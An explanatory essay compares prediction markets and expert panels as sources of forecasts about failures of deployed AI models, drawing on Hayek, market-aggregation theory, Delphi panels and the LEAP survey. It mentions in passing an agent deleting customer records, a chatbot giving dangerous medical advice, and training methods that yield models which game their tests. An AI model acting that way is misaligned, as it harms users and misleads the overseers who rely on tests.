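# Prediction markets and expert panels as sources of knowledge about AI failures: does Hayek's argument carry over?

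## What is being compared

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on whether a stated event will happen. The price moves with what traders believe, and most users read it as the probability of the event. An expert panel is a chosen group of specialists who each judge a question. An organiser then combines their judgements by a set procedure. Both methods combine what several people know into a single number that somebody can act on.

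The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people use scattered knowledge that no central board could collect, and researchers who run prediction markets have long cited his argument in support of these markets. It is much less clear whether the argument holds for failures of AI models. A developer or regulator deciding what to do about a model already in public use could consult a prediction market, an expert panel, or both, and the two might disagree.

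### Event contracts

An event contract pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on the statement "Developer D will report a serious incident involving model M by 31 December" trades at 5 cents.

A buyer pays the 5 cents. If D reports such an incident in time, the buyer collects $1 and is 95 cents up; if not, the 5 cents is gone. A trader who puts the chance at 10% expects to collect 10 cents per contract on average, so buying looks like a bargain, and enough buying pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 1% would rather hold the opposite contract, a "No", which pays $1 if the deadline passes without a report. On the exchange Polymarket, as *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) explains, holders can always redeem one Yes plus one No for a dollar's worth of digital currency. The two prices therefore have to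 sum to about $1, and a No on model M costs 95 cents. (If the pair cost 97 cents, anyone could buy both and pocket the difference.)

Traders usually deal with one another through a public list of offers. Some markets instead use a market maker, a person or program that always offers to buy and sell, so people can trade even when no other trader is present.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, oversees exchanges that offer these contracts to the public. No statute defines "event contract", according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), but the agency has used the term since at least 2008. Exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. Most of the trading is unrelated to AI. Sports reportedly make up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, a leading exchange, according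 to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts involving certain listed activities, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The statute behind the rule lists unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming.

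Somebody also has to rule on whether the event happened. This ruling, called the settlement, decides who gets paid, and it can go wrong over a single word. Kalshi and Polymarket both ran contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. Fortune (2026) reported that she danced, but nobody could tell whether she was singing along. Kalshi settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, instead of ruling either way. Polymarket's contract resolved to Yes, and that result was then disputed. The words "serious", "involving" and "report" are at least as open to dispute as "perform".

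### Why 5 cents means 5%

People usually read a Yes contract at 60 cents as suggesting a 60% chance, at least in a liquid market (one with plenty of people ready to trade). By the same reading, traders give D's report a 5% chance. But traders disagree with each other, so it is unclear whose estimate the 5% is.

The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out a case in which the price exactly equals the average belief among traders. Their traders are moderately cautious: an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are (formally, they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth). Such a trader buys

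contracts = wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

and sells when the result is negative. Suppose three equally rich traders put the chance of a report at 2%, 3% and 10%. At a price of 5 cents, the trader at 10% wants to buy exactly as many contracts as the other two together want to sell. So the price stays at 5 cents, which is the average of the three beliefs. Now double the wealth of the trader at 10%. The price rises to 6.25 cents, although nobody has learned anything new about model M.

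Wolfers and Zitzewitz were answering the sceptical argument in Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004). Manski had assumed that traders care only about average profit and stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. If a Yes contract costs 5 cents, one such trader with $1 can buy twenty. The matching No contracts cost 95 cents each, so buying twenty takes nineteen traders with $1 each. The market therefore balances when just 5% of traders think the chance is above 5%. The traders' average belief could then lie anywhere between 0.25% and 9.75%, which is a very wide range for anyone deciding whether to withdraw a model.

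Manski's traders are an extreme case. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that with more ordinary caution, and beliefs that are not too spread out, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief. A one-point gap is small for a contract at 50 cents but is a fifth of the price at 5 cents, and the gaps in their model are also widest near $0 and $1. Anyone who reads the price as a probability therefore assumes that traders have a suitable attitude to risk, that rich and poor traders do not differ systematically in their beliefs, and that the interest traders forgo while waiting for settlement is too small to matter. Even if these assumptions hold, the price is an average of opinions, which can be wrong.

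### Conditional contracts

D will often care less about the overall chance of an incident than about what to do. Suppose D is deciding whether to release M with an extra safeguard S, such as a filter that blocks some requests. A conditional contract is an event contract in which the exchange cancels and refunds all trades unless a stated condition is met. One such contract could be conditional on releasing M without S, and another on releasing M with it.

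The economist Robin Hanson set out this method in *Policy Markets* in 1996, using a pair of bets on war. The organiser calls off one bet if Bill Clinton loses the presidential election and the other if he wins. The difference between the two prices estimates whether war is more likely under Clinton. The cases for model M are as follows.

| What D does | Contract "if released without S" | Contract "if released with S" |
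|---|---|---|
| Releases M without S, reports a serious incident by 31 December | Yes pays $1 | Refund |
| Releases M without S, reports none | No pays $1 | Refund |
| Releases M with S, reports a serious incident by 31 December | Refund | Yes pays $1 |
| Releases M with S, reports none | Refund | No pays $1 |
| Does not release M | Refund | Refund |

Whenever D releases M with S, the exchange refunds every trade in the "without S" contract, whether or not D reports an incident.

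The refund makes the price conditional. A trader neither gains nor loses if the condition fails, so only the chance of an incident if it holds matters to the trade. Suppose the "without S" contract trades at 8 cents and the "with S" contract at 4 cents, and traders are sure that D will release M but think there is only a one-in-four chance that D will drop the safeguard. A quarter of 8 plus three quarters of 4 gives 5 cents, the price of the original contract.

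Hanson also described a version that needs no refunds. One asset costs 25 cents and pays $1 if D drops the safeguard. Another costs 2 cents and pays $1 if D drops the safeguard and then reports an incident. Dividing 2 by 25 gives the same 8%.

Conditional prices give conditional probabilities, which do not imply causation, as the blogger dynomight warns in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. So we can't conclude from these prices that S halves the risk.

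A decision market is a set of conditional contracts, one for each option, whose prices someone uses to choose between the options. In the simplest rule that Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) describe in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, the organiser picks the option with the highest predicted chance of a good outcome. Here, that option is releasing M with S. Decision markets are used in practice on a small scale. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an October 2026 research note by the digital-asset firm Galaxy, reports that these markets controlled $50.5 million across 22 organisations that run on cryptocurrency networks.

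### Expert panels and forecasting polls

To put the same question to an expert panel, D might pick five specialists, some who test models for dangerous behaviour and some who investigate incidents. The organiser gives each of them the same file on M and asks for a private probability with reasons. The panellists then read one another's reasons, argue, and revise their estimates. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the estimates stay anonymous through several rounds of this.

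The organiser then combines the answers, and the choice of rule can change the result considerably. If the final estimates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 15%, the mean is 5% and the median is 3%. The organiser asks the conditional question twice, once for release with S and once for release without it, and can also ask how much difference S would make, and why.

In a forecasting poll, many people state probabilities, are scored for accuracy, and have their answers combined by formula. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) treats expert elicitation as another name for the same method, but in practice the two differ in how participants are chosen. The organiser of an expert panel picks members for their knowledge of the subject, whereas a poll can start with hundreds of generalists and rank them by their scores. The Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting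 tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, called the top 2% of its forecasters each season "superforecasters".

The project's formula favoured recent forecasts and gave far more weight to people with good records: in ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. It then pushed the average away from 50%, using

adjusted p = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

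with *a* set at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. Applied to an average of 5% for model M, those settings give 1.2% and 2.0%. The project had tuned them on geopolitical questions, and I would not assume that they suit AI incidents.

Polls can handle conditional questions too. The forecasting site Metaculus lets people forecast an event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it does not. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that only the forecast whose assumption turns out to be true is scored. Leaving the other forecast unscored serves the same purpose as refunding trades in a conditional market when the condition is not met.

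### Failures and milestones

A deployed model failure is harmful or unintended behaviour by an AI model in real use rather than in a laboratory test. Examples include an agent deleting a customer's records while tidying a database, or a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice.

People who write contracts often define failure more narrowly. One question on Mantic, a site that posts market questions, is whether there will be a loss of control over an AI system by the end of 2026. It resolves as No if the damage is less than $100 million, if people misused the system, or if the system was operating as designed, even if it caused harm. The deleted records would probably be excluded by the damage threshold alone. A contract like this can therefore have a low price even when there are many AI failures.

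The contract on model M has a different gap, because it pays only if an incident is reported. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious incident and D would report one in four. The right price is then 5 cents, and a reader who takes that as the chance of an incident underestimates it by a factor of four.

A capability milestone is a level of performance that a model reaches, such as 90% on a public mathematics test. Developers like to announce milestones, and outsiders with access to the model can often rerun the test. Failures are scattered, the people who see them may not recognise them, and developers may prefer not to disclose them. A good record of forecasting milestones is therefore only partial evidence of skill at forecasting failures.

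### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. Suppose the market's probability for D's report is 5% and a panel's is 20%.

| Outcome | Market at 5% | Panel at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No report (0) | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.20² = 0.04 |
| Report (1) | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.80² = 0.64 |

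The market does better if nothing happens and the panel does better if something does, so one event settles very little. Over twenty similar contracts of which one ends in a report, the market would average 0.0475 and the panel 0.07. The score rewards honesty in the long run: if the true rate is 5%, no other constant answer beats 5%. It is not very sensitive at this end of the scale, though. Someone who answered 0% all twenty times would score 0.05, almost level with the market. (Atanasov and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions their figures are double those on the scale here.)

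### Where the two sides part

No published study appears to have directly compared markets and expert panels on failures of deployed models. The evidence comes mostly from elections, geopolitics and business, so the case for either method depends on how well that evidence applies to AI failures.

Access to knowledge may matter most. D's own staff probably know more about M than anyone, but a market benefits from their knowledge only if they are allowed to trade. Panel members can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the test results. In a thin market, with few traders or little money, a single small order could also move the price from 5 cents to 10. Past accuracy ought to help decide between the methods, but the result depends heavily on which experts and which markets one compares.

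Other disputes concern what the number means. If the "without S" contract trades at 8 cents and the "with S" contract at 4, D still needs to know whether adding S would lower the risk. For a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, the right price is a tenth of a cent, and few people will tie up money to correct an error that small. D might also trade in the market while being able to influence both the event and the report of it. A panel, in turn, is open to pressure from whoever appoints it.

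## The case for markets

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should plan a whole economy or many people should each plan their own part. He thought the answer depended mainly on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people already know. Much of this knowledge consists of facts about a particular time and place, rather than scientific knowledge. Someone knows that a machine is standing idle, that a colleague has a skill nobody uses, or that a warehouse has spare stock. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by using space on cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty.

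A central board can't easily collect facts like these. They go out of date quickly, and the board would have to receive them as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality. A decision may depend on those differences. So Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices supply the missing information.

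In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply disappears or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. A few people learn of this directly, and the price rises. Tens of thousands of users then economise on tin or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so the people who use those adjust as well. Hardly any of them know what happened, and Hayek stressed that it makes no difference to them which of the two causes made tin scarce. The price doesn't show the cause, which Hayek considered a strength because each user needs so little information to do the right thing.

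Hayek also made a concession that matters for AI. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, but added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. In a market, nobody has to choose them. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade, and people who are usually mistaken lose money and have less to trade with. Wolfers and Zitzewitz pointed out in 2004 that an efficient market doesn't need every trader to be rational, as long as rational traders make the marginal trade.

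### From tin to event contracts

If the price of tin can convey scattered facts about tin, the price of the event contract on model M might convey scattered facts about M. A hospital that has seen M give dangerous advice buys the contract at 5 cents, the price rises, and D learns that something may be wrong without hearing from the hospital. Hanson designed markets for this purpose. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a proposal from June 2026, calls its argument "a modern rendition of a classic Hayekian case for prices".

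But a tin price guides people who already use tin. When it doubles, they all have a reason to use less, whatever they believe about mines, because they have to pay it. When the incident contract goes from 5 cents to 20, nobody at D pays more for anything. D gets only information from the contract and has to work out what to do. The contract price also doesn't show the cause, which D needs. A canning factory can save tin without knowing why it is scarce, but D can't repair M without knowing whether the problem is a bad update, a new trick for getting round a filter, or one careless customer.

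Hayek also wanted to move decisions to the people with the relevant knowledge, whereas withdrawing a model is a central decision that one firm makes for every user. A contract that helps D make that decision therefore relies on only half of his argument, the claim that prices condense what many people know.

Finally, people trade tin because they need it, so the information in the price is a by-product. Someone who trades an event contract purely for profit has reason to wonder why anyone would take the other side, so an organiser may have to subsidise the trading. In return, the organiser gets a precise question with a definite answer, whereas a tin price mixes everything that affects tin. Anyone can also check a series of settled event contracts to see how accurate the prices were.

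### Local and scientific knowledge of AI failures

Some knowledge about AI failures is local in Hayek's sense. A nurse notices that M has been rounding doses wrongly since Tuesday. An administrator knows that her company has connected M to its live customer database without a backup. An engineer at D knows that his team switched off a monitor to save money. Nobody could derive these facts from a general theory of language models, and a table of incidents would omit much of the detail. It might, for example, record a deleted database as "data loss" whether or not there was a backup.

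Other knowledge is scientific, such as why a training method produces models that game their tests, whether a filter that stops one attack will stop similar ones, and how far laboratory behaviour carries over to real use. A panel of good specialists may already know most of what there is to know about these questions. So the argument for markets is strongest where a failure depends on how and where people use M, and weakest where it depends on properties that every copy of M shares.

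Local knowledge isn't always scattered, either. If D keeps logs of what M does for each customer, one firm holds the kind of facts that would be spread across thousands of firms in the tin trade. The more of the relevant knowledge D already has, the less a public market can add.

### How trades could pool evidence

Suppose the contract on M opens at 2 cents, and everyone agrees that 2% was the right estimate before any new evidence came in. The nurse, the administrator and the engineer each hold one piece of evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if D will report an incident as if D won't (a likelihood ratio of 4). The pieces are also independent once we know whether D will report, so learning one piece wouldn't then change the probability of the others.

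A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. One piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 49, which is a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5%. Each of the three therefore puts the probability at about 7.5%, which is also their average. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds by 4 three times, giving 64 to 49, which is a probability of 64/113, or about 57%.

The average is so far off because it counts three separate warnings as one. The Good Judgment Project's formula for ordinary teams, which pushes an average away from 50%, would increase the error by lowering 7.5% to 2.3%. The formula doesn't take into account that the three started from 2% and each moved upwards.

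*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) shows how successive trades could do better, using Hanson's market scoring rule. An automated market maker posts an opening probability, and traders take turns replacing the current probability with their own. After settlement, each trader receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. With the Brier score and $1,000 per point of improvement, the three trades would pay as follows.

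| Trader | Price before | Price after | If D reports | If D does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2 cents | 7.5 cents | gains $106 | loses $5 |
| Administrator | 7.5 cents | 24.6 cents | gains $286 | loses $55 |
| Engineer | 24.6 cents | 56.6 cents | gains $380 | loses $260 |

Traders have to treat earlier trades as evidence, as the administrator does. Her own evidence justifies only 7.5%, which is already the price. She raises the price to 24.6 cents because she infers from the nurse's trade that somebody saw something worth a factor of 4, which makes the odds 16 to 49. If she ignored the nurse's trade, she would see no reason to trade, and neither would the engineer, so the price would stay at 7.5 cents.

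The same reasoning can also produce a badly wrong price. Suppose all three traders had based their views on the same alarming post online. They would then have only one piece of evidence between them, and the right probability would be 7.5%. If they mistook one another's trades for fresh evidence, they would still push the price to 57 cents, and nobody could tell from the price alone whether they had three pieces of evidence or one.

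### What the theory requires

The administrator has what economists call rational expectations, meaning that she allows for what the price reveals about other people's knowledge. Radner showed in 1979 that there is generally an equilibrium in which prices reveal everything traders know. But Ostrovsky notes that Radner's model does not account for traders who act strategically. A trader with a large stake might hide what she knows, or trade the wrong way at first to mislead the others.

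Ostrovsky proved that information still gets pooled, in every equilibrium, if the security is "separable". A security is not separable if, under some set of starting beliefs, every trader expects the same value whatever she has privately learned, even though that value may be wrong. If a security is separable, then whenever doubt about its value remains, at least one trader might know something that makes a trade profitable. If the price settled while such doubt remained, that trader would repeatedly pass up a profit, which can't happen in equilibrium. So the price has to end up at the value implied by everyone's pooled information.

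Securities are separable when their value rises or falls steadily with the sum of the traders' signals. The contract on M meets this condition because multiplying odds amounts to adding their logarithms. With this contract, honest trading can also be in the traders' own interest. Ostrovsky cites a 2007 result by Chen and colleagues, who showed that a logarithmic version of the scoring rule has an equilibrium in which every trader immediately moves the price to her true belief, if signals are independent in the sense used above.

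Now suppose instead that M fails only when the versions don't match. An incident happens if D has updated M and the customer hasn't updated its own software, or the other way round. Each update has a 50% chance of having happened. The engineer knows whether one has happened, and the administrator knows whether the other has. Each still sees a 50% chance of an incident, so the price stays at 50 cents and neither wants to trade. In a meeting, one could ask the other about the update they know about, and together they could then tell for certain whether there would be an incident.

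This example, adapted from one of Ostrovsky's, depends on its exact probabilities. If the chance that D had updated M were 60%, the administrator's estimate would be either 40% or 60%, depending on her own software, and an honest trade would reveal what she knew. An organiser can also repair some such markets by adding contracts. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) describes a pair of securities that each fail the separability test alone but pass it together. In this example, a second contract on whether D has updated M would be enough. But the organiser would have to suspect a version mismatch to add it, and people tend not to write contracts about unexpected interactions.

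The theorem also assumes that traders share starting beliefs, don't mind risk, and can keep revising the price indefinitely. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note that small changes in traders' private information can destroy separability, and they address this by letting traders acquire more signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, both in theory and in an experiment, that separable securities stop pooling information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike betting on unknown odds. Many people facing a new kind of AI failure seem to fit that description.

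Actual traders also fall short of the theory. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had groups of three AI agents trade a yes-or-no contract, each with private signals that together revealed the answer. The signals were arranged in four ways, all separable, so the theory predicted full pooling in each. In the first 1,772 markets, the median probability given to the right answer was almost 100% in the two easier arrangements, 73% in the third and 50% in the hardest, no better than chance. Letting the agents post public comments made no significant difference. Newer models, tested in April 2026, did better in the first three arrangements but not in the hardest, where they hedged near 50% instead of being confidently wrong.

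The hardest arrangement requires more than two steps of reasoning about what other traders know, and most people in comparable experiments also stop at about two. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. This suggests that a price on M would be a better guide to what is in the newspapers than to what the nurse knows. The price could still add something, because even half of the private information might be more than anyone at D has.

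### Orange juice and shuttle shares

The two best-known field examples come from markets that existed for other reasons. Roll (1984), in *Orange Juice and Weather*, studied the price of frozen concentrated orange juice because more than 98% of US production took place around Orlando, Florida. Weather in that small region therefore drove supply, and the juice price could not affect the weather. Roll compared movements in juice futures, which are contracts for later delivery at a price agreed now, with errors in the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts for central Florida.

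The price movements were related to forecast errors that only came to light afterwards. Vaughan Williams explains in *Can orange juice help forecast the weather?* that a forecaster can use this result by lowering the official temperature forecast when the juice price closes above its opening price. Roll told a newspaper that traders had their own meteorologists and a bigger incentive than the weather bureau to get the forecast right. This suggests a second argument for markets, separate from pooling, which is that the chance of profit gives people a reason to find out things that nobody yet knows.

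Temperature surprises explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in orange juice returns, a statistically significant but seemingly weak relationship. Later writers cited this as a sign that prices move for no good reason. *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?* (Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues, 2003) disputed that interpretation. A fall from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit does oranges no harm, while a fall from 30 to 25 can ruin the crop, so most temperature changes should not affect the price. At temperatures close to or below freezing, the paper's model explained about half of the variation in returns. Freezing days made up only 4.5% of winter days but accounted for two-thirds of the winter variation in returns.

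So prices can respond strongly to rare news that matters and hardly at all to other news, which is what D would want. But juice traders find out every morning whether they were right about the night before, have decades of freezes to learn from, and can profit from a large existing trade. Traders in a contract on M would start with none of these advantages.

The second example is closer to an AI failure because it concerns a technical fault that insiders already knew about. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, tracked the shares of the four main contractors that day. By 11:52, the New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. The other three firms' shares fell sharply at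 first but recovered most of their losses by the close.

| Firm | Role in the shuttle | Share price change that day | Share of sales from NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −11.86% | 18.23% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.25% | 10.95% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −2.48% | 11.86% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.14% | 8.53% |

The next day's *New York Times* reported fears of a fuel tank leak, which would have implicated Martin Marietta. In June, after more than four months of work, a presidential commission found that the O-rings, seals in Thiokol's boosters, had failed in the cold. Thiokol depended more on NASA than the other contractors did, but Maloney and Mulherin calculate that lost shuttle business alone would have cut its share price by only about 4.5%. The actual fall reduced the company's value by about $200 million, close to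 their rough estimate of what the accident eventually cost it.

The result is impressive, but it's a single case, and a blind guess among four firms would be right a quarter of the time. Maloney and Mulherin also couldn't find out who brought the knowledge to the market. They found no recorded trades by Thiokol insiders that day, although junior engineers didn't have to report theirs. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the halt avoided about $114,000 in losses, so if informed traders caused the fall, they made very little from it. Maloney and Mulherin still connect the case to Hayek and conclude that securities markets can bring unorganised knowledge together.

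For a developer, the period before the launch matters more, and trading showed no sign of trouble then. NASA and Thiokol had known about the O-ring problem for at least a year, and Thiokol engineers recommended postponing the launch on the morning it took place. Yet Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual price movements or trading volume around earlier launches, and Thiokol's shares were slightly up just before the explosion. An event contract on the launch might have done better, because a small risk to one flight hardly changes the value of a company. But it would have helped only if someone who knew about the seals had been free and willing to trade.

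Even after the crash, the share prices singled out a company but did not show what had failed. Investigators had to establish that the seals were at fault before NASA could fly again.

### A proposal for funded AI markets

Few people have much to gain from producing detailed forecasts about AI, so *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* asks AI developers, large technology companies and philanthropic donors to pay for markets. Most of its suggested contracts concern jobs and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. Others would cover AI capabilities, such as scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test. None of its examples concerns failures of deployed models.

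A funder could put money in directly by offering to trade on both sides of a contract and bearing any losses. The preferred option in the proposal is sponsorship, in which the funder pays traders who post offers that make the market easier to use. These traders still stake their own money on being right. The hope is that enough sponsorship at the start will attract enough trading for the market to continue later without sponsorship.

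The proposal has four tests for a good contract:

- **Verifiability.** Anyone can check the outcome. A contract on whether AI will have caused sales of the breakfast cereal Cheerios to double fails, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI.
- **Stability.** Someone will keep publishing the figure, measured the same way, until the contract ends.
- **Robustness to gaming.** The quantity is too large for a trader to move. A few million dollars might distort the sales of one product but not official employment figures for a major occupation.
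- **Attention.** Enough people care about the question to trade on it.

The contract on M does badly on this list. The proposal rules out anything that rests on a single company's voluntary disclosure, and D could settle this contract as "No" by keeping quiet. Incidents that regulators or courts recorded would be a sounder basis, but they would leave out any that never reached those bodies. A count across many developers would be harder for any one firm to distort, but D would learn much less about M from it. The easiest contracts to run are therefore likely to be the least useful for decisions about a particular model.

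The proposal does not settle how much sponsorship is needed before prices become informative. According to its footnotes, traders who buy contracts as insurance could bias a price, and crowds of amateurs copying one another could move it away from the facts. One reader commented that if a few big sponsors with similar views dominate the trading, the market can be busy and the price can suggest confidence even if no new knowledge has gone into it.

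## The case for expert panels

D could assemble five specialists within days, and they would answer the question even if nobody else cared about it. A market on model M needs people with money and a reason to take the other side of a trade. When nobody trades, the price reflects only one person's last opinion.

Panels can also explain their answers. If a panel's estimate goes from 5% to 20%, its members can name the filter they are worried about and D can test it, whereas D has to guess why the incident contract went from 5 cents to 20. D's engineers can correct the panel too, for instance by pointing out that they replaced that filter last week.

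D can also show panellists its incident logs and unreleased test results in confidence, but it would have to publish them to give all traders the same evidence.

Expert panels can address some useful questions that prediction markets can't settle. For example, nobody can observe how many incidents would have happened last year without safeguard S, so no exchange could settle a contract on how many it prevented. Specialists can still estimate the number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel et al., 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 international experts assessed 24 AI risks. They rated how likely and how severe each harm was, and judged which sectors were most vulnerable and who was most responsible. No event will show who was right about responsibility, so nobody can score those answers. Readers have to judge them by the reasons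 given or by the experts' record on other questions.

### How a structured panel works

In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person often speaks first and everyone else adjusts. Structured procedures prevent this by having people write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's.

In a Delphi panel, the organiser sends questions to members, who need never meet, and collects their estimates and reasons. The organiser then returns an anonymous summary, typically the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers. Members whose estimates fall outside that range explain why. Everyone then revises their estimates, and the organiser repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

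The IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed, has two rounds of estimates with a discussion between them. The name stands for its four steps. For model M they would go like this:

1. **Investigate.** Each member reads the file on M alone and writes down the lowest plausible probability of a reported incident, then the highest, then a best guess, with reasons. Giving the two limits first makes people consider evidence on both sides before they commit to a number.
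2. **Discuss.** The organiser shows everyone the estimates under code names. A facilitator asks what would have to be true for the highest and lowest figures to be right, and checks that everyone has read the question the same way.
3. **Estimate.** Each member gives a second private estimate. Nobody has to agree with anyone.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates by a rule chosen in advance, often a plain average.

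The check on wording in the second step can matter a great deal. Suppose one member says 20%, meaning the chance of a serious incident, and another says 5%, meaning the chance that a serious incident happens and D reports it. If both think D would report one incident in four, they agree about M. Averaging their first estimates would give 12.5%, which is neither member's answer to either question.

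### How discussion pools evidence or loses it

Averaging the private estimates of the nurse, the administrator and the engineer gives 7.5%, but their combined evidence justifies about 57%. If they explain their estimates to one another, each hears two new facts and can work out the higher figure without inferring anything from trades.

Discussion helps even more when the evidence overlaps. If all three had read the same alarming post, they would probably discover this within a minute of comparing reasons. Traders can't discover such an overlap if they see only one another's orders.

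But people don't always share what only they know. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave members of small groups different facts about candidates for student office. After discussion, the groups usually failed to choose the candidate whom the combined facts favoured. A nurse on a panel of AI researchers might decide that her dosing story is too minor to raise.

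Herding, where people move towards others' estimates without learning anything new, can leave a panel with a worse estimate than it would have reached without discussion. Suppose a famous researcher who has none of the three pieces of evidence joins the panel and opens with 2%. If all four members had answered privately, their average would have been 6.1%. If the other three each move halfway towards 2%, the average falls to 4.1%, even further from 57%. The estimates are also closer together, which D could easily mistake for growing confidence.

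Anonymity keeps panel members from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still herd towards the median that the organiser circulates. D can partly check for this by keeping the first-round estimates. If the estimates converged and nobody offered a new reason, D has little cause to prefer the second-round estimates.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The main working example in AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. It has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's launch paper. At launch, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer new questions every month and explain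 their forecasts in writing. Their explanations in the first three rounds totaled 1.7 million words.

Most of the questions have answers that anyone will be able to check, so the organisers can score members as the deadlines pass and find out which individuals and professions are most accurate. For some questions that no outside source can settle, members predict what the panel itself will say later, which gives the organisers something to score and reward.

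The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. Participants estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave it a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Participants most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

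The experts in this wave were also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
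|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the smallest figures, though, because answers about tiny probabilities depend on how the question is asked. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other unlikely events for comparison, it was 1 in 15 million. The institute is testing how much the format matters in LEAP.

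The written explanations are more useful here than the probability estimates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A government reading these explanations can learn that a lot depends on how it responds to the first serious incidents, which it couldn't learn from a market price of 5 cents.

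LEAP is evidence that organisers can keep a large expert panel running on AI questions, but its forecasts are of limited use to D for decisions about M. They cover the whole world over years or decades, and a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion would exclude almost every failure D has to deal with.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anyone judging M in particular needs to see D's own records. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to their records. These evaluators inspect and report rather than forecast, but they could sit on a panel or prepare the file its members read.

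Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. But some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An outsider with access only to the model could test it for months and never learn that an engineer had switched off a monitor.

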